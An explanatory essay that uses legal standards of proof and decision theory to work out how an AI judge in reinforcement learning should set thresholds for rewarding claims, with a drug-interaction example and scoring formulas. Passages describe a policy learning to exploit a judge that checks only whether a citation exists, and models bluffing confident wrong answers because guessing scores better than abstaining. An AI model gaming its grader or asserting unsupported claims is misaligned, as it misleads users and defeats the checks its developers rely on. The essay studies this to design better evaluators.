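# What standard of proof an AI evaluator should require before rewarding a claim

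## How courts decide that proof is enough, and how AI judges award reward

A standard of proof is a rule about how strong the evidence for a claim must be before a decision-maker treats the claim as true. Courts have long used such standards along with the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is insufficient. The same two problems arise in training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes answers, another program (the judge) scores them, and the policy is automatically adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The judge often cannot check everything the policy asserts, so it needs a rule, written or unwritten, for how much evidence earns reward and what happens when there is none.

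### Burdens and standards in court

"Burden of proof" covers two things. The burden of production is the duty to present some evidence on a point, and a party who presents none can lose before the question reaches a jury. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows that the burden of persuasion can decide a close case. Brian Schaffer's parents thought their school district's plan for his learning disabilities was inadequate, so they moved him to a private school and asked the district to pay. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. After a federal court put the burden on the district, the same judge reconsidered, described the evidence as in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden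 back on the parents, because the party asking for relief ordinarily carries it.

Other defaults are possible. The U.S. Department of Labor once did the opposite for certain claims by sick or injured workers. Under its "true doubt" rule, at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the worker won when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court thought the Schaffers' most plausible argument was that nobody should have to prove facts that only the other side knows. The majority answered that parents could already see the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation. The Schaffers' argument also applies to training, where often only the policy could identify a claim's source.

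The standard of proof sets how much evidence the party with the burden needs. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital against his will, the U.S. Supreme Court placed three standards on a continuum. The lowest, preponderance of the evidence, governs ordinary disputes over money. The claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not, and the two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally. The highest, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, governs criminal trials, where society takes on almost all of that risk. Clear and convincing evidence lies between them, and the Court required proof at that level before the state could commit Addington indefinitely.

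A food distributor in Washington lost an overtime case because it had not shown by clear and convincing evidence, the middle standard of proof, that its sales representatives fell under an exemption. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. It held that the default standard in American civil cases is preponderance of the evidence, unless a statute or the Constitution requires more or the government seeks to take unusually coercive action against an individual, such as revoking citizenship.

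The choice of standard can decide a case by itself. In *In re Winship* (1970), a New York family court had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. When his lawyer objected that the proof was not beyond a reasonable doubt, the trial judge agreed but still applied the state's preponderance rule. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision, under which the boy had faced up to six years in a training school.

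Justice Harlan's concurring opinion in that case explains what a standard of proof does, and almost all of his explanation applies to a machine. A fact-finder cannot be certain about a past event and can only form a belief about what probably happened. That belief will sometimes be wrong, and the result may be that an innocent person is convicted or a guilty one acquitted. A higher standard makes wrongful convictions rarer and wrongful acquittals more common, so the choice of standard reflects a view about which mistake is worse. In training, the corresponding mistakes are false acceptance, which means rewarding a false claim, and false rejection, which means not rewarding a true one. Once each mistake is assigned a number for how bad it is, a short formula gives the threshold.

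Courts do not put numbers on standards of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* reports that scholars often read preponderance as a probability above 0.5 and, for the sake of discussion, assume 0.9 or 0.95 for the criminal standard. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody had yet invented a way to measure the intensity of human belief. A program that scores claims between 0 and 1 avoids that difficulty only if the claims it scores at 0.9 turn out true about nine times in ten.

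There is also dispute over whether a high probability is enough. In a standard puzzle from the encyclopedia, a bus injures a man in the dark, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company owns 75% of the buses in town. The probability that Blue Bus is responsible seems to be 0.75, well above one half, yet most lawyers would call the evidence insufficient. One explanation is that the ownership figure would be the same whichever company's bus hit him. Whether or not that explains legal proof, the same problem is a serious defect in a judge used for training. Suppose the judge accepts a medical claim because the policy is usually right about medicine. The policy's track record is the same whether the claim is true or false, so both kinds of claim earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing about the difference.

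### Why a court must still decide

Courts sometimes have to rule even when the evidence doesn't settle what happened. In the House of Lords case *In re B (Children)* (2008), the trial judge had been unable to say whether sexual abuse had taken place in a family. Lord Hoffmann said that the law has only two values, 0 and 1, so a court cannot find that something might have happened. If the party with the burden of proof fails to discharge it, the court returns 0 and treats the event as not having happened. Baroness Hale explained that this protects people, because if a lingering suspicion were enough for the authorities to intervene, the accused parent would in effect have to prove that nothing happened.

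Both Hale and the majority in *Schaffer* thought courts seldom need the tie-breaker, since they can usually decide on the evidence. Courts can do so because they have two sides with lawyers, documents and witnesses. A training judge may have only one answer and a few reference pages, so its evidence will probably be insufficient much more often.

An AI judge also has to recognise when the evidence falls short of the required standard. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) argue that AI in real courtrooms must do this to apply a burden of proof, and they describe language models as notoriously poor at assessing their own certainty. A model that doesn't notice the shortfall will guess instead of applying the burden of proof.

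### One answer on its way through training

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take clarithromycin, an antibiotic, with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The policy's answer contains three claims.

- Clarithromycin raises the level of simvastatin in the blood. The answer cites simvastatin's official prescribing information, which supports the claim.
- Muscle pain from the combination usually starts within the first week. The answer gives no source, and nothing in the judge's reference material bears on the timing.
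- The patient can safely take both by leaving twelve hours between the tablets. The prescribing information contradicts this: simvastatin has to stop for the length of the antibiotic course.

The available evidence contradicts the twelve-hour claim. It neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about timing, which is therefore unsupported but may well be true.

The policy writes the timing claim one word or word-fragment at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities over what could come next. The judge then receives the question, the answer and any reference material the designers have supplied. The judge can be a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key when the task is arithmetic, but for prose it is usually another language model with written instructions. Such models already grade work in many fields. In law, the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes their use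 in evaluating legal AI systems and in rating how relevant past cases are to a search. After the judge returns a score, the update changes the policy's internal numbers very slightly, so that the words of a well-scored answer become more probable in that context and the words of a badly scored one become less probable.

If the judge rewards the timing claim, the policy becomes a little more likely to write that sentence again, and to write other specific, confident claims without a source. A court gives reasons that later litigants can read, but in the basic form of this loop the policy receives only the score. A point therefore has the same effect whether the judge awarded it because the claim was true or because it sounded true.

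The designers also have to decide whether the judge rules on each claim or on the whole answer. Courts face a similar problem, which the encyclopedia calls the conjunction paradox. If a claimant must prove two independent facts and proves them to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, each meets the civil standard, but the probability that both are true is only 0.42. Likewise, an answer with thirty claims can pass on every claim and still very probably contain an error. But if the drug answer gets a single overall score, the training update raises or lowers the probability of its good first claim and its dangerous third claim together.

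### Scores count only against the group

One family of methods, which became common after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024, compares each score with those of the policy's other attempts at the same question. The policy answers the question several times, say eight, and the judge scores each attempt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score and, in the original version, divides by the spread of the scores. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce attempts that scored above the average and less likely to produce those that scored below it.

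Suppose a question depends on a single claim. An accepted claim earns 1 point, while a rejected claim or an "I don't know" (an abstention) earns 0. If the judge accepts two of the eight attempts, the average is 0.25. The accepted attempts are 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it, so the update discourages an honest abstention exactly as much as a rejected false claim.

If a rejected claim now scores −1, two acceptances, two abstentions and four rejections average −0.25. An abstention still scores 0, which is now above average, so the policy learns to abstain more. Later in training, the policy might get six attempts accepted and abstain on the other two. The average is then 0.75, so a score of 0 is below average and the policy learns to abstain less. Whether training encourages "I don't know" therefore depends on how well the policy's other attempts are scoring at the time,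 not only on the points the designer assigns to it.

If all eight attempts receive the same score, every difference from the average is zero, so the policy gets no training signal from that question. This happens whether the judge accepts every attempt or rejects them all.

### What the judge can and cannot check

Claims differ in how fully a judge can check them. An arithmetic claim, such as 17 times 24 is 408, is checkable because a program can confirm it with very little computation. A historical statement with a citation is partly checkable. The judge can open the source and see whether it contains the statement, but the source may be wrong, or other historians may disagree with it. A judgement that a research plan is promising is uncheckable in practice, since the only real test is to carry out the research, which could take years.

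How well a judge can check a claim depends partly on its sources and tools. A judge that has only the prescribing information can't check the timing claim in the drug answer, but one that can search the medical literature can partly check it. Most of what people ask chatbots about in medicine, law or history is probably also only partly checkable.

In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Addington's argument for the criminal standard of proof, partly because that standard is suited to specific, knowable facts, such as whether the accused did the act, whereas psychiatric diagnosis rests largely on impressions and interpretation. A state might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone is both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, and patients who desperately need care would then not get it. A training judge that demanded near-certainty about research plans, which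 nobody can fully check either, would create a similar problem. If it rejected all eight plans in a group, the policy would learn nothing about planning. If some of the eight attempts abstained instead, and scored better than the rejected plans, the policy would learn to stop proposing plans.

### The judge's threshold and the policy's threshold

The acceptance threshold is the level of support at which the judge accepts a claim. It is different from the assertion threshold, which is the level of confidence above which the policy earns more, on average, by making a claim than by abstaining. The assertion threshold depends heavily on the points for each outcome.

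The standard a judge applies to a claim can be very different from the confidence a policy needs before asserting it. Suppose a judge accepts a claim only when it finds the claim at least 95% likely to be true. If an accepted claim earns 1 point, and rejections and abstentions both earn 0, then even a guess with a one-in-twenty chance of acceptance scores better on average than abstaining, so the policy's threshold for asserting is effectively zero. If a rejection instead loses 3 points, the policy needs to be more than 75% confident of acceptance before asserting anything, even though the judge's standard hasn't changed. The decision to sue is a rough equivalent in the courts, since it depends on fees and possible damages as well as on the standard of proof at trial.

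In the drug example, the acceptance threshold sets how much support the cited claim about blood levels needs. The assertion threshold determines whether a policy with 60% confidence in its sentence about the timing of muscle pain has any incentive to omit it.

### Where the comparison with courts is weak

Much of the law's caution exists to protect the person on trial. The *Winship* majority relied on the boy's liberty and on the stigma of a finding against him. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further, arguing that a wrongful conviction does a moral harm beyond the suffering it causes, and that accused people have a right to have that harm weighted consistently. On this view, a standard of proof that varies from case to case is hard to defend. In training, however, a verdict is neither just nor unjust to the model being trained. It matters because it affects the model's later behaviour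 and the people who will rely on it, so a designer may set different standards for drug doses and film trivia without wronging anybody.

A bigger difference is how often the same judge rules. The *Addington* opinion observes that countless thousands of people share fact-finding, and one jury's odd habit seldom affects cases other than its own. In training, the same judge with the same instructions may rule millions of times, so its mistakes do not average out. If an official-looking link is enough to get a claim rewarded once, it will probably be enough again on another question, in another group of eight.

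The policy also adapts to the judge, because each update strengthens whatever raised the score. Litigants learn what persuades a court too, but they have an opponent who can cross-examine them, and the basic training loop has no such opponent. Suppose the judge in the drug example checks that a citation is present but not what the cited page contains. Early in training this might do little harm, because most of the policy's citations are genuine. But some attempts will happen to cite the prescribing information for the claim about muscle pain, the judge will accept them, and the update will make that habit more common. The same check, at the same threshold, then lets through far more false claims than it did when the designers tested it.

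## Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

In 1968, the American legal scholar John Kaplan published a formula that derives a standard of proof from how bad each kind of mistake would be. It comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The method is to multiply the loss from each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the lowest total. Ligertwood's *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976) explains how Kaplan applied this to a jury, and the same steps work for an AI evaluator used in training.

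Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. If the judge accepts the claim, it makes a mistake only if the claim is false, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × C(false acceptance). If it rejects the claim, it makes a mistake only if the claim is true, so the expected cost of rejecting is p × C(false rejection). Accepting is cheaper when

p × C(false rejection) > (1 − p) × C(false acceptance),

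which rearranges to

p > C(false acceptance) / [C(false acceptance) + C(false rejection)].

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The table gives the threshold for several ratios, along with the legal standards that Kaplow (2013) illustrates with these numbers in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*.

| Cost of a false acceptance, if a false rejection costs 1 | Threshold | Legal standard |
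|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Preponderance of the evidence |
| 3 | 75% | Clear and convincing evidence |
| 9 | 90% | Beyond a reasonable doubt, on a lower reading |
| 19 | 95% | Beyond a reasonable doubt, on a higher reading |
| 99 | 99% | None |

Near the top of the scale, small increases in the threshold correspond to large increases in the ratio of error costs. Going from 90% to 95% more than doubles the ratio, and going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by about five.

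The cost of a false acceptance is the value of rejecting that false claim minus the value of accepting it, and the cost of a false rejection is the value of accepting that true claim minus the value of rejecting it. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, starts with a separate value for each of the four possible outcomes of a trial, then sets both correct outcomes to zero because both do full justice. Several critics of Kaplan object that a correct conviction and a correct acquittal may not be equally good. In training, the two kinds of correct verdict often differ in value, since rewarding a useful true claim probably teaches the policy more than refusing to reward a silly false one. The formula still holds if designers measure each cost as the difference defined above.

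### A film date and a drug dose

Suppose the policy gives a film's release year in one answer and a drug's maximum daily dose in another. The judge assigns each claim a 90% probability of being true.

Rewarding a wrong release date and refusing to reward a right one both do little harm. If the designers treat the two mistakes as equally bad, accepting has an expected loss of 0.1 and rejecting 0.9, so the judge accepts. For the dose, they might decide that rewarding a wrong figure is 99 times as bad as refusing to reward a right one. Accepting then has an expected loss of 9.9 and rejecting 0.9, so the judge rejects the dose claim even though it is as well supported as the release date.

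Medical claims don't always need a high threshold. Kaplow describes a treatment that saves the life of anyone who has a certain disease and does modest harm to anyone who doesn't. If the benefit is a hundred times the harm, a doctor should give it to a patient with only a 20% chance of having the disease. Similar reasoning applies to a warning that two drugs are dangerous together. If the warning is false, the reader makes an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, but if a true warning is left out, the reader may be badly hurt. If leaving out a true warning were 19 times as bad as giving a false one, the threshold would be 5%.

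A judge with that threshold would reward unqualified claims that are almost certainly false. Günther sees the same problem with thresholds below one half, which would have a court convict people it thought were probably innocent. He chooses the costs so that this cannot happen. The problem is easier to avoid in training, because the policy can write that the two drugs *may* be dangerous together, and the judge can hold that weaker claim to an ordinary high standard.

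Kaplow criticizes the preponderance rule more broadly for treating the two costs of error as equal, when they often differ by orders of magnitude in either direction. This argument concerns decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a drug or a nuclear plant. Kaplow derives a different rule for standards that also affect how people behave beforehand.

### How much evidence reaches the threshold

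A judge can use Bayes' theorem to check whether the evidence meets the probability threshold that the formula gives. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A 90% threshold means final odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence needed depends heavily on the starting odds.

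If 80% of the policy's past claims of this kind were true, the starting odds are 4 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 2.25 is enough to reach the 90% threshold. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that civil cases should start at even odds, which would raise the required ratio to 9. Günther interprets the presumption of innocence as a starting probability of one minus the threshold, here 10%. The evidence must then be 81 times as probable if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent.

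The policy's track record is the most accurate of these starting points but probably the worst for training. Once 95% of the policy's claims are true, the starting odds of 19 to 1 exceed the 9 to 1 threshold, and the judge would accept every claim without looking at evidence. This is the Blue Bus problem again, where Cheng puts the likelihood ratio of the ownership figure close to 1. A judge with fixed starting odds avoids the problem, but it rejects some true claims that a judge using the track record would accept.

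A cost ratio also doesn't determine how many mistakes of each kind the judge will make. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many writers have inferred from this a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that this threshold can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries tell guilty from innocent defendants and how many defendants are guilty. Suppose a judge with a 91% threshold sees a thousand claims, each 95% likely to be true. It accepts them all, making about 50 false acceptances and no false rejections. Justice Harlan's more modest claim in *Winship*, where he cited Kaplan, still holds.

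### When asserting a claim pays

A similar calculation gives the policy's assertion threshold. Let a be the points for a correct answer, b the points for abstaining and c the points for a wrong answer, and let p now be the policy's confidence that the judge will mark the answer correct. Asserting earns p × a + (1 − p) × c on average, while abstaining earns b. As long as a is greater than c, asserting pays when

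p > (b − c) / (a − c).

The policy need not calculate anything for this to affect it, because training strengthens whichever option scores better on average.

If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the threshold is zero, as described earlier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scoring helps explain why models bluff. They asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A random date is right only about once in 365 times, but it scores better on average than "I don't know".

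Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the designers want the policy to have before it answers. Putting a = 1, b = 0 and c = −t/(1 − t) into the formula gives

[t/(1 − t)] / [1 + t/(1 − t)].

The denominator simplifies to 1/(1 − t), so the expression equals t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3, 90% needs 9 and 95% needs 19. With a penalty of 3, guessing the birthday at random scores about −2.99 on average, so abstaining is far better.

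These penalties equal the cost ratios in the table. A designer who thinks a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection can set the penalty to 9, and a policy with accurate confidence will then get more reward by asserting only what it is at least 90% sure of. This assumes that the judge marks every answer correctly.

The formula also explains the groups of eight attempts described earlier. With a 1-point penalty, the threshold was 50%, so abstaining scored better than asserting when the judge accepted two of six assertions and worse when it accepted all six.

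Adding the same number to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the threshold. A designer who dislikes negative scores can therefore set a 75% threshold by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The designer can also penalize abstention, since a user who asks a question usually wants an answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9, deducting half a point for abstaining lowers the threshold from 90% to 85%.

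A strict judge and a heavy penalty both discourage the policy from making claims, and their effects add up. Suppose the policy is certain of a true claim, but a judge with a high acceptance threshold finds enough support for only 80% of such claims. With a penalty of 9 for each rejection, asserting the claim earns an average of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point, so the policy learns to leave it out.

One way to soften this is to drop the yes-or-no verdict. A court generally cannot hold a defendant partly liable in proportion to the probability of guilt, and MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* list this among the concerns about Kaplan's approach. A training judge, however, can vary the reward with the probability. If it thinks a claim has probability p of being true, it can award p − 9(1 − p) points, which is 0.5 at 95%, zero at 90% and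 −1 at 80%. With an all-or-nothing verdict, the award would jump from −9 to 1 as the claim's probability crossed 90%. The graded version works only if the judge's probabilities are accurate.

### Answers with many claims

Suppose an answer contains twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. Every claim meets a 95% standard, but the probability that all twenty are true is only 0.95^20, or about 36%. For that probability to reach 95%, each claim would have to be about 99.7% likely to be true. Requiring this of each claim means treating a false acceptance as roughly 390 times as bad as a false rejection, instead of 19 times.

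This is the conjunction paradox, which lawyers have argued about for decades. In Cheng's version, a plaintiff proves negligence, causation and injury to a probability of 0.6 each. If the three are independent, the probability that all three are true is only 0.216.

Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, attribute the paradox to the mistaken assumption that proving each element is enough for the plaintiff to win. Proving each element is necessary, but logic doesn't make it sufficient, and they find that jury instructions in most American jurisdictions don't clearly do so either. They think the plaintiff must also prove the claim as a whole. In a negligence case with four independent elements, that requires an average probability of about 0.84 for each element. They accept that this seems harsh on plaintiffs but consider that a poor reason to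 reject the multiplication rule.

They also point out that the elements of a real case are seldom independent. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first, and so on, which often gives a much higher result. The same is true of a policy's answers. If all twenty claims come from one reliable page and the only real doubt is whether the page is right, they will mostly be true or false together. The probability of an error-free answer could then be anywhere from 36% to 95%, and a judge that scores claims one at a time cannot determine where in that range it falls.

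The costs of error can determine whether the standard should apply to each claim or to the whole answer. In a list of twenty film facts, each error does its own small harm, and the expected number of errors is one whether or not the claims are independent. The evaluator should judge each of these claims separately, because rejecting the whole list over one wrong date would waste nineteen correct facts. In a dosing schedule, or a mathematical proof in which every step relies on the one before, a single error can ruin the result. The threshold should then apply to the whole answer, and be set by comparing the cost of rewarding an answer that contains any error with the cost of refusing one that contains none.

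### Comparing rival accounts

Some evidence scholars would avoid the conjunction problem by changing what a court compares. Cheng starts from the same error costs as Kaplan but argues that a civil jury weighs the plaintiff's story against the defendant's story. The plaintiff wins if

P(plaintiff's story, given the evidence) / P(defendant's story, given the evidence) > 1.

The familiar 0.5 threshold follows only if the defendant's story is just that the plaintiff is wrong. Suppose the parties dispute two independent elements, speeding and causation, and each has a probability of 0.6. The plaintiff's full story then has a probability of 0.36. The defendant could tell three other stories: speeding without causation (0.24), causation without speeding (0.24), and neither (0.16). Cheng's rule compares the plaintiff's story with each of these separately, so the plaintiff wins every comparison even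 though the plaintiff's story is probably false.

This rule would be dangerous if applied to the answer with twenty claims. The version in which every claim is true has a probability of 36%, while any particular version with exactly one error has a probability of about 2%. The answer would pass because the all-true version is 19 times as likely as any one of those alternatives, even though there is a 64% chance that the answer contains an error. In a dosing schedule, an error in any line could harm the patient.

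The comparison also depends on how broadly the rival story is defined. "I was not speeding" is far more probable than "I was driving at exactly 39 miles an hour", because it includes that speed and many others. Cheng would let a party group possibilities within a legal element but not across elements. A chatbot's answer has no such elements to determine which possibilities can be grouped.

Schachtman Law's *Reinventing the Burden of Proof*, a legal blog post, raises a further objection to Cheng. A defendant who offers no evidence can properly win by discrediting the plaintiff's expert in cross-examination, but a ratio with nothing on the defendant's side is undefined or enormous. Cheng assumes that the plaintiff has first met the burden of production, and suggests that a jury will construct the best story it can for a defendant who gives none. The basic training loop has no defendant. The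 judge could compare the eight attempts with one another, but if all eight repeat the same false dose, the best of them still wins, so a judge that compares attempts would also need a minimum standard.

The theory of relative plausibility, associated mainly with the evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, relies even less on numbers. Under it, fact-finders ask which side's explanation is better and whether it is better by enough to meet the standard. They consider how coherent and simple each explanation is, how much of the evidence it covers and how well it fits with what they already know. Allen and Stein (2013), in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, argue that this works better in practice than mathematical probability because it matches how people naturally reason and avoids the paradoxes. They are arguing against both Kaplow and Cheng.

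Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility versus Probabilism*, replies that the two camps describe the same activity at different levels. Relative plausibility describes the task of comparing explanations, and probability is one way to carry it out, just as "sorting" describes what a program does to a list of numbers and a particular sorting procedure describes how. Lazic relies on a result by the physicist Richard Cox, who showed that degrees of plausibility must follow the rules of probability if they meet a few consistency conditions, such as giving the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. Relative plausibility then equals the odds of one explanation against the other.

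That seems right about explanations in general, but Lazic's treatment of conjunction is weaker. Lazic notes that two independent claims at 0.7 each have a joint probability of only 0.49, but that multiplying their odds, 0.7/0.3 by 0.7/0.3, gives 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour. That figure compares the 0.49 chance that both claims are true with the 0.09 chance that both are false. It leaves out the 0.42 chance that exactly one is false, which is most of the danger in a two-step dosing instruction. Lazic gives a better response to the paradox in saying that probability theory cannot settle whether the law should require each claim or the whole to meet the standard, because that is a question of policy.

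Clermont (2019), in *Staying Faithful to the Standards of Proof*, proposes replacing traditional probability with a comparison between how strongly a fact-finder believes a fact and how strongly it disbelieves it. In Clermont's earlier work, as Schwartz and Sober describe it, a whole case is as strong as its weakest element, so elements at 60% and 70% give a case at 60%. Schwartz and Sober object that the result in Clermont's own example depends on rounding the 70% up to certainty. The rule would also work badly in training, because twenty claims at 95% each would together count as 95%, the same as one claim, and the policy could add nineteen more chances of error without lowering its score.

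### Choosing costs that nobody knows

The main difficulty with the formula is that nobody knows what values to put into it. Laudan and Saunders (2009), in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, report that after more than fifty years of work, legal scholars still disagree significantly about how desirable each trial outcome is, and even about the right equations. If Blackstone's ten to one is read as a ratio of costs, the formula gives a criminal standard of 91%. A British law reform committee wrote in the 1970s that convicting the guilty is as much in the public interest as acquitting the innocent. Ligertwood shows that if this means the two errors are equally bad, the formula gives 50%.

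Günther tries to derive the relative severity of the two errors from criminal sentences. If every three years in prison add one unit of severity, a thirty-year sentence for murder makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which puts the threshold at 91%. A four-year maximum for shoplifting, with the fine, gives 57%. Günther presents this only as a proof of concept and leaves open how many years should count as one unit and whether severity should rise in proportion to years. Choosing a different unit would change the threshold for the same crime.

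Ligertwood raises a more serious worry about who sets the costs. A jury trying a man for one of a string of burglaries might reason that letting the burglar go would be disastrous, and that convicting this man would do little harm even if he were innocent, since he is unemployed, has no family to support and has a bad reputation. The formula would then allow a conviction on slight evidence. Criminal courts instead apply the same standard whatever the consequences. An AI judge allowed to estimate the costs afresh for each answer could make a similar mistake, justifying a low threshold whenever a claim would be very valuable if true.

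The remedy is to fix the costs before the judge sees any answers. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), a well-known attack on the use of mathematics in trials, Tribe thought that lawmakers rather than juries might use a model like Kaplan's, and only to set standards for the whole system. The U.S. Supreme Court likewise held in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) that courts must set the standard in advance, because the parties need to know how they will share the risk of error. For training, the designers could assign a cost ratio to each broad kind of claim, such as doses, legal deadlines and film dates, and write the resulting thresholds into the judge's instructions.

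A rough estimate of the cost ratio may be good enough. If the designers choose a ratio of 9 when the right figure is 18, their threshold is 90% instead of about 95%, which changes the verdict only on claims whose probability falls between the two. Most judges' own inaccuracy will probably cause more errors than that. The same factor of two matters more when the ratio is low, since moving from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 50% to 67%.

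Any threshold implies a judgment about the costs of error, even if no one has estimated them. A threshold of t is the best choice only if a false acceptance is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a false rejection. Suppose a judge is told to accept whatever "seems plausible" and in practice accepts claims at 30%. It is behaving as if refusing a true claim were more than twice as bad as rewarding a false one. Günther suggests calculating in both directions, from costs to threshold and from threshold to costs, and adjusting them until both seem reasonable.

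A designer might choose a threshold because it is simple or easy to audit, without believing in the cost ratio it implies. But the threshold minimises the expected cost of mistakes only if that ratio is correct, so checking the ratio can quickly expose a bad rule. For example, a single 90% threshold for every subject is right only if a false acceptance is nine times as costly as a false rejection, whether the claim is about a film's release date or a drug dose.

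## Setting the threshold for its effect on behaviour

The cost formula compares the expected harm of accepting a claim with that of rejecting it, treating the claim as already made. But a training judge's verdicts also affect which claims the policy makes later, and a threshold that minimises mistaken verdicts can fail to give the policy any incentive to make true claims rather than false ones. Economists have studied the same problem in accident law, where a ruling settles a past dispute and also affects how careful other people will be.

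### What taking care is worth

In *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, Demougin and Fluet (2007) consider someone, such as a doctor, who can take high or low care. Low care saves the doctor an amount c and causes the patient a loss of L. The court cannot observe the choice and has only evidence, such as the patient's later health, that is more likely after one level of care than the other. A doctor who loses the case pays L.

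Because the evidence is imperfect, some careful doctors lose and some careless ones win. Taking care lowers the risk of paying but doesn't remove it, so the doctor takes care only if c is no more than

L × [P(liable after low care) − P(liable after high care)].

If courts made 80% of careless doctors and 30% of careful ones pay L, taking care would be worth half of L. If they made 95% of both groups pay, taking care would be worth nothing, even though more careless doctors would pay.

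The rule that best encourages care makes the difference between the probability of liability after low care and the probability after high care as large as possible. Treating a certain body of evidence as enough for liability raises the first probability by the chance of that evidence after low care, and the second by its chance after high care. The court should therefore impose liability exactly when the evidence is more likely after low care than after high care. The proportion of doctors who are careless to begin with doesn't affect this rule.

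Demougin and Fluet give an example with six possible bodies of evidence, a to f, where f is the most incriminating. The table shows what happens as the court accepts weaker and weaker evidence of carelessness.

| Evidence that leads to liability | Careless people who pay | Careful people who pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| f only | 13% | 1% | 12 points |
| e or f | 46% | 20% | 26 points |
| d, e or f | 62.6% | 37% | 25.6 points |
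| c, d, e or f | 95.4% | 71% | 24.4 points |
| Any | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Counting evidence e against the defendant strengthens the incentive to take care, because e is about 1.7 times as likely after low care as after high care. Evidence d is slightly more likely after high care, so counting it against the defendant weakens that incentive.

In training, a false claim takes the place of carelessness and a rejection takes the place of liability. The difference becomes

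P(rejected if false) − P(rejected if true) = P(accepted if true) − P(accepted if false).

The right-hand side is Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a diagnostic test separates sick people from healthy ones. A J of 1 means the judge never makes a mistake, and a J of 0 means it accepts true and false claims equally often. The average reward for a true claim exceeds that for a false one by J times the gap between the scores for acceptance and rejection. Subtracting a group's average from every score leaves that difference unchanged.

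Suppose an accepted claim scores 1 and a rejected one 0, and the designers deduct 0.3 points for a search. If the policy would get a claim wrong without the search and right with it, searching raises its expected score only when J is above 0.3. A judge as good as the best court in the table, with a J of 0.26, would train the policy not to search. The designers could widen the gap between the scores, as a court could by awarding more than the patient's loss. With the best court in the table, damages of nearly four times L would give the doctor the full incentive to take care.

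### A probable claim that should earn nothing

The rule that maximises J can conflict with a rule based on the overall probability that a claim is true. Suppose 90% of the policy's claims about when side effects begin are true. The judge compares each claim with an old textbook, which contradicts 60% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones. A contradiction is therefore twice as likely when a claim is false, so it halves the odds of truth from 9:1 to 4.5:1. A claim that the textbook contradicts is still about 82% likely to be true.

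A judge with a threshold of 50% or 75% would accept that claim, and every other claim too, since those the textbook agrees with are more probable. In a thousand claims it would make 100 mistakes, all of them false acceptances, and its J would be zero. A judge that rejected whatever the textbook disagreed with would reject 270 true claims and accept 40 false ones. It would make 310 mistakes instead of 100, but it would accept 70% of true claims and only 40% of false ones. Its J would be 0.3, so the policy would gain from being right.

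The reverse happens with a weak policy. If only 20% of its claims are true, agreement with the textbook raises the probability to only about 30%. A judge with a 50% threshold would reject everything, so the policy would learn nothing. The incentive rule would accept the claims that agree with the textbook, even though most of them are false, and J would again be 0.3.

In both cases the incentive rule accepts a claim when the evidence has made it more probable than it was before. Its probability threshold is therefore the share of the policy's claims that are true, which is 90% for the strong policy and 20% for the weak one. A judge can get the same result by starting every claim at even odds and using a threshold of 50%.

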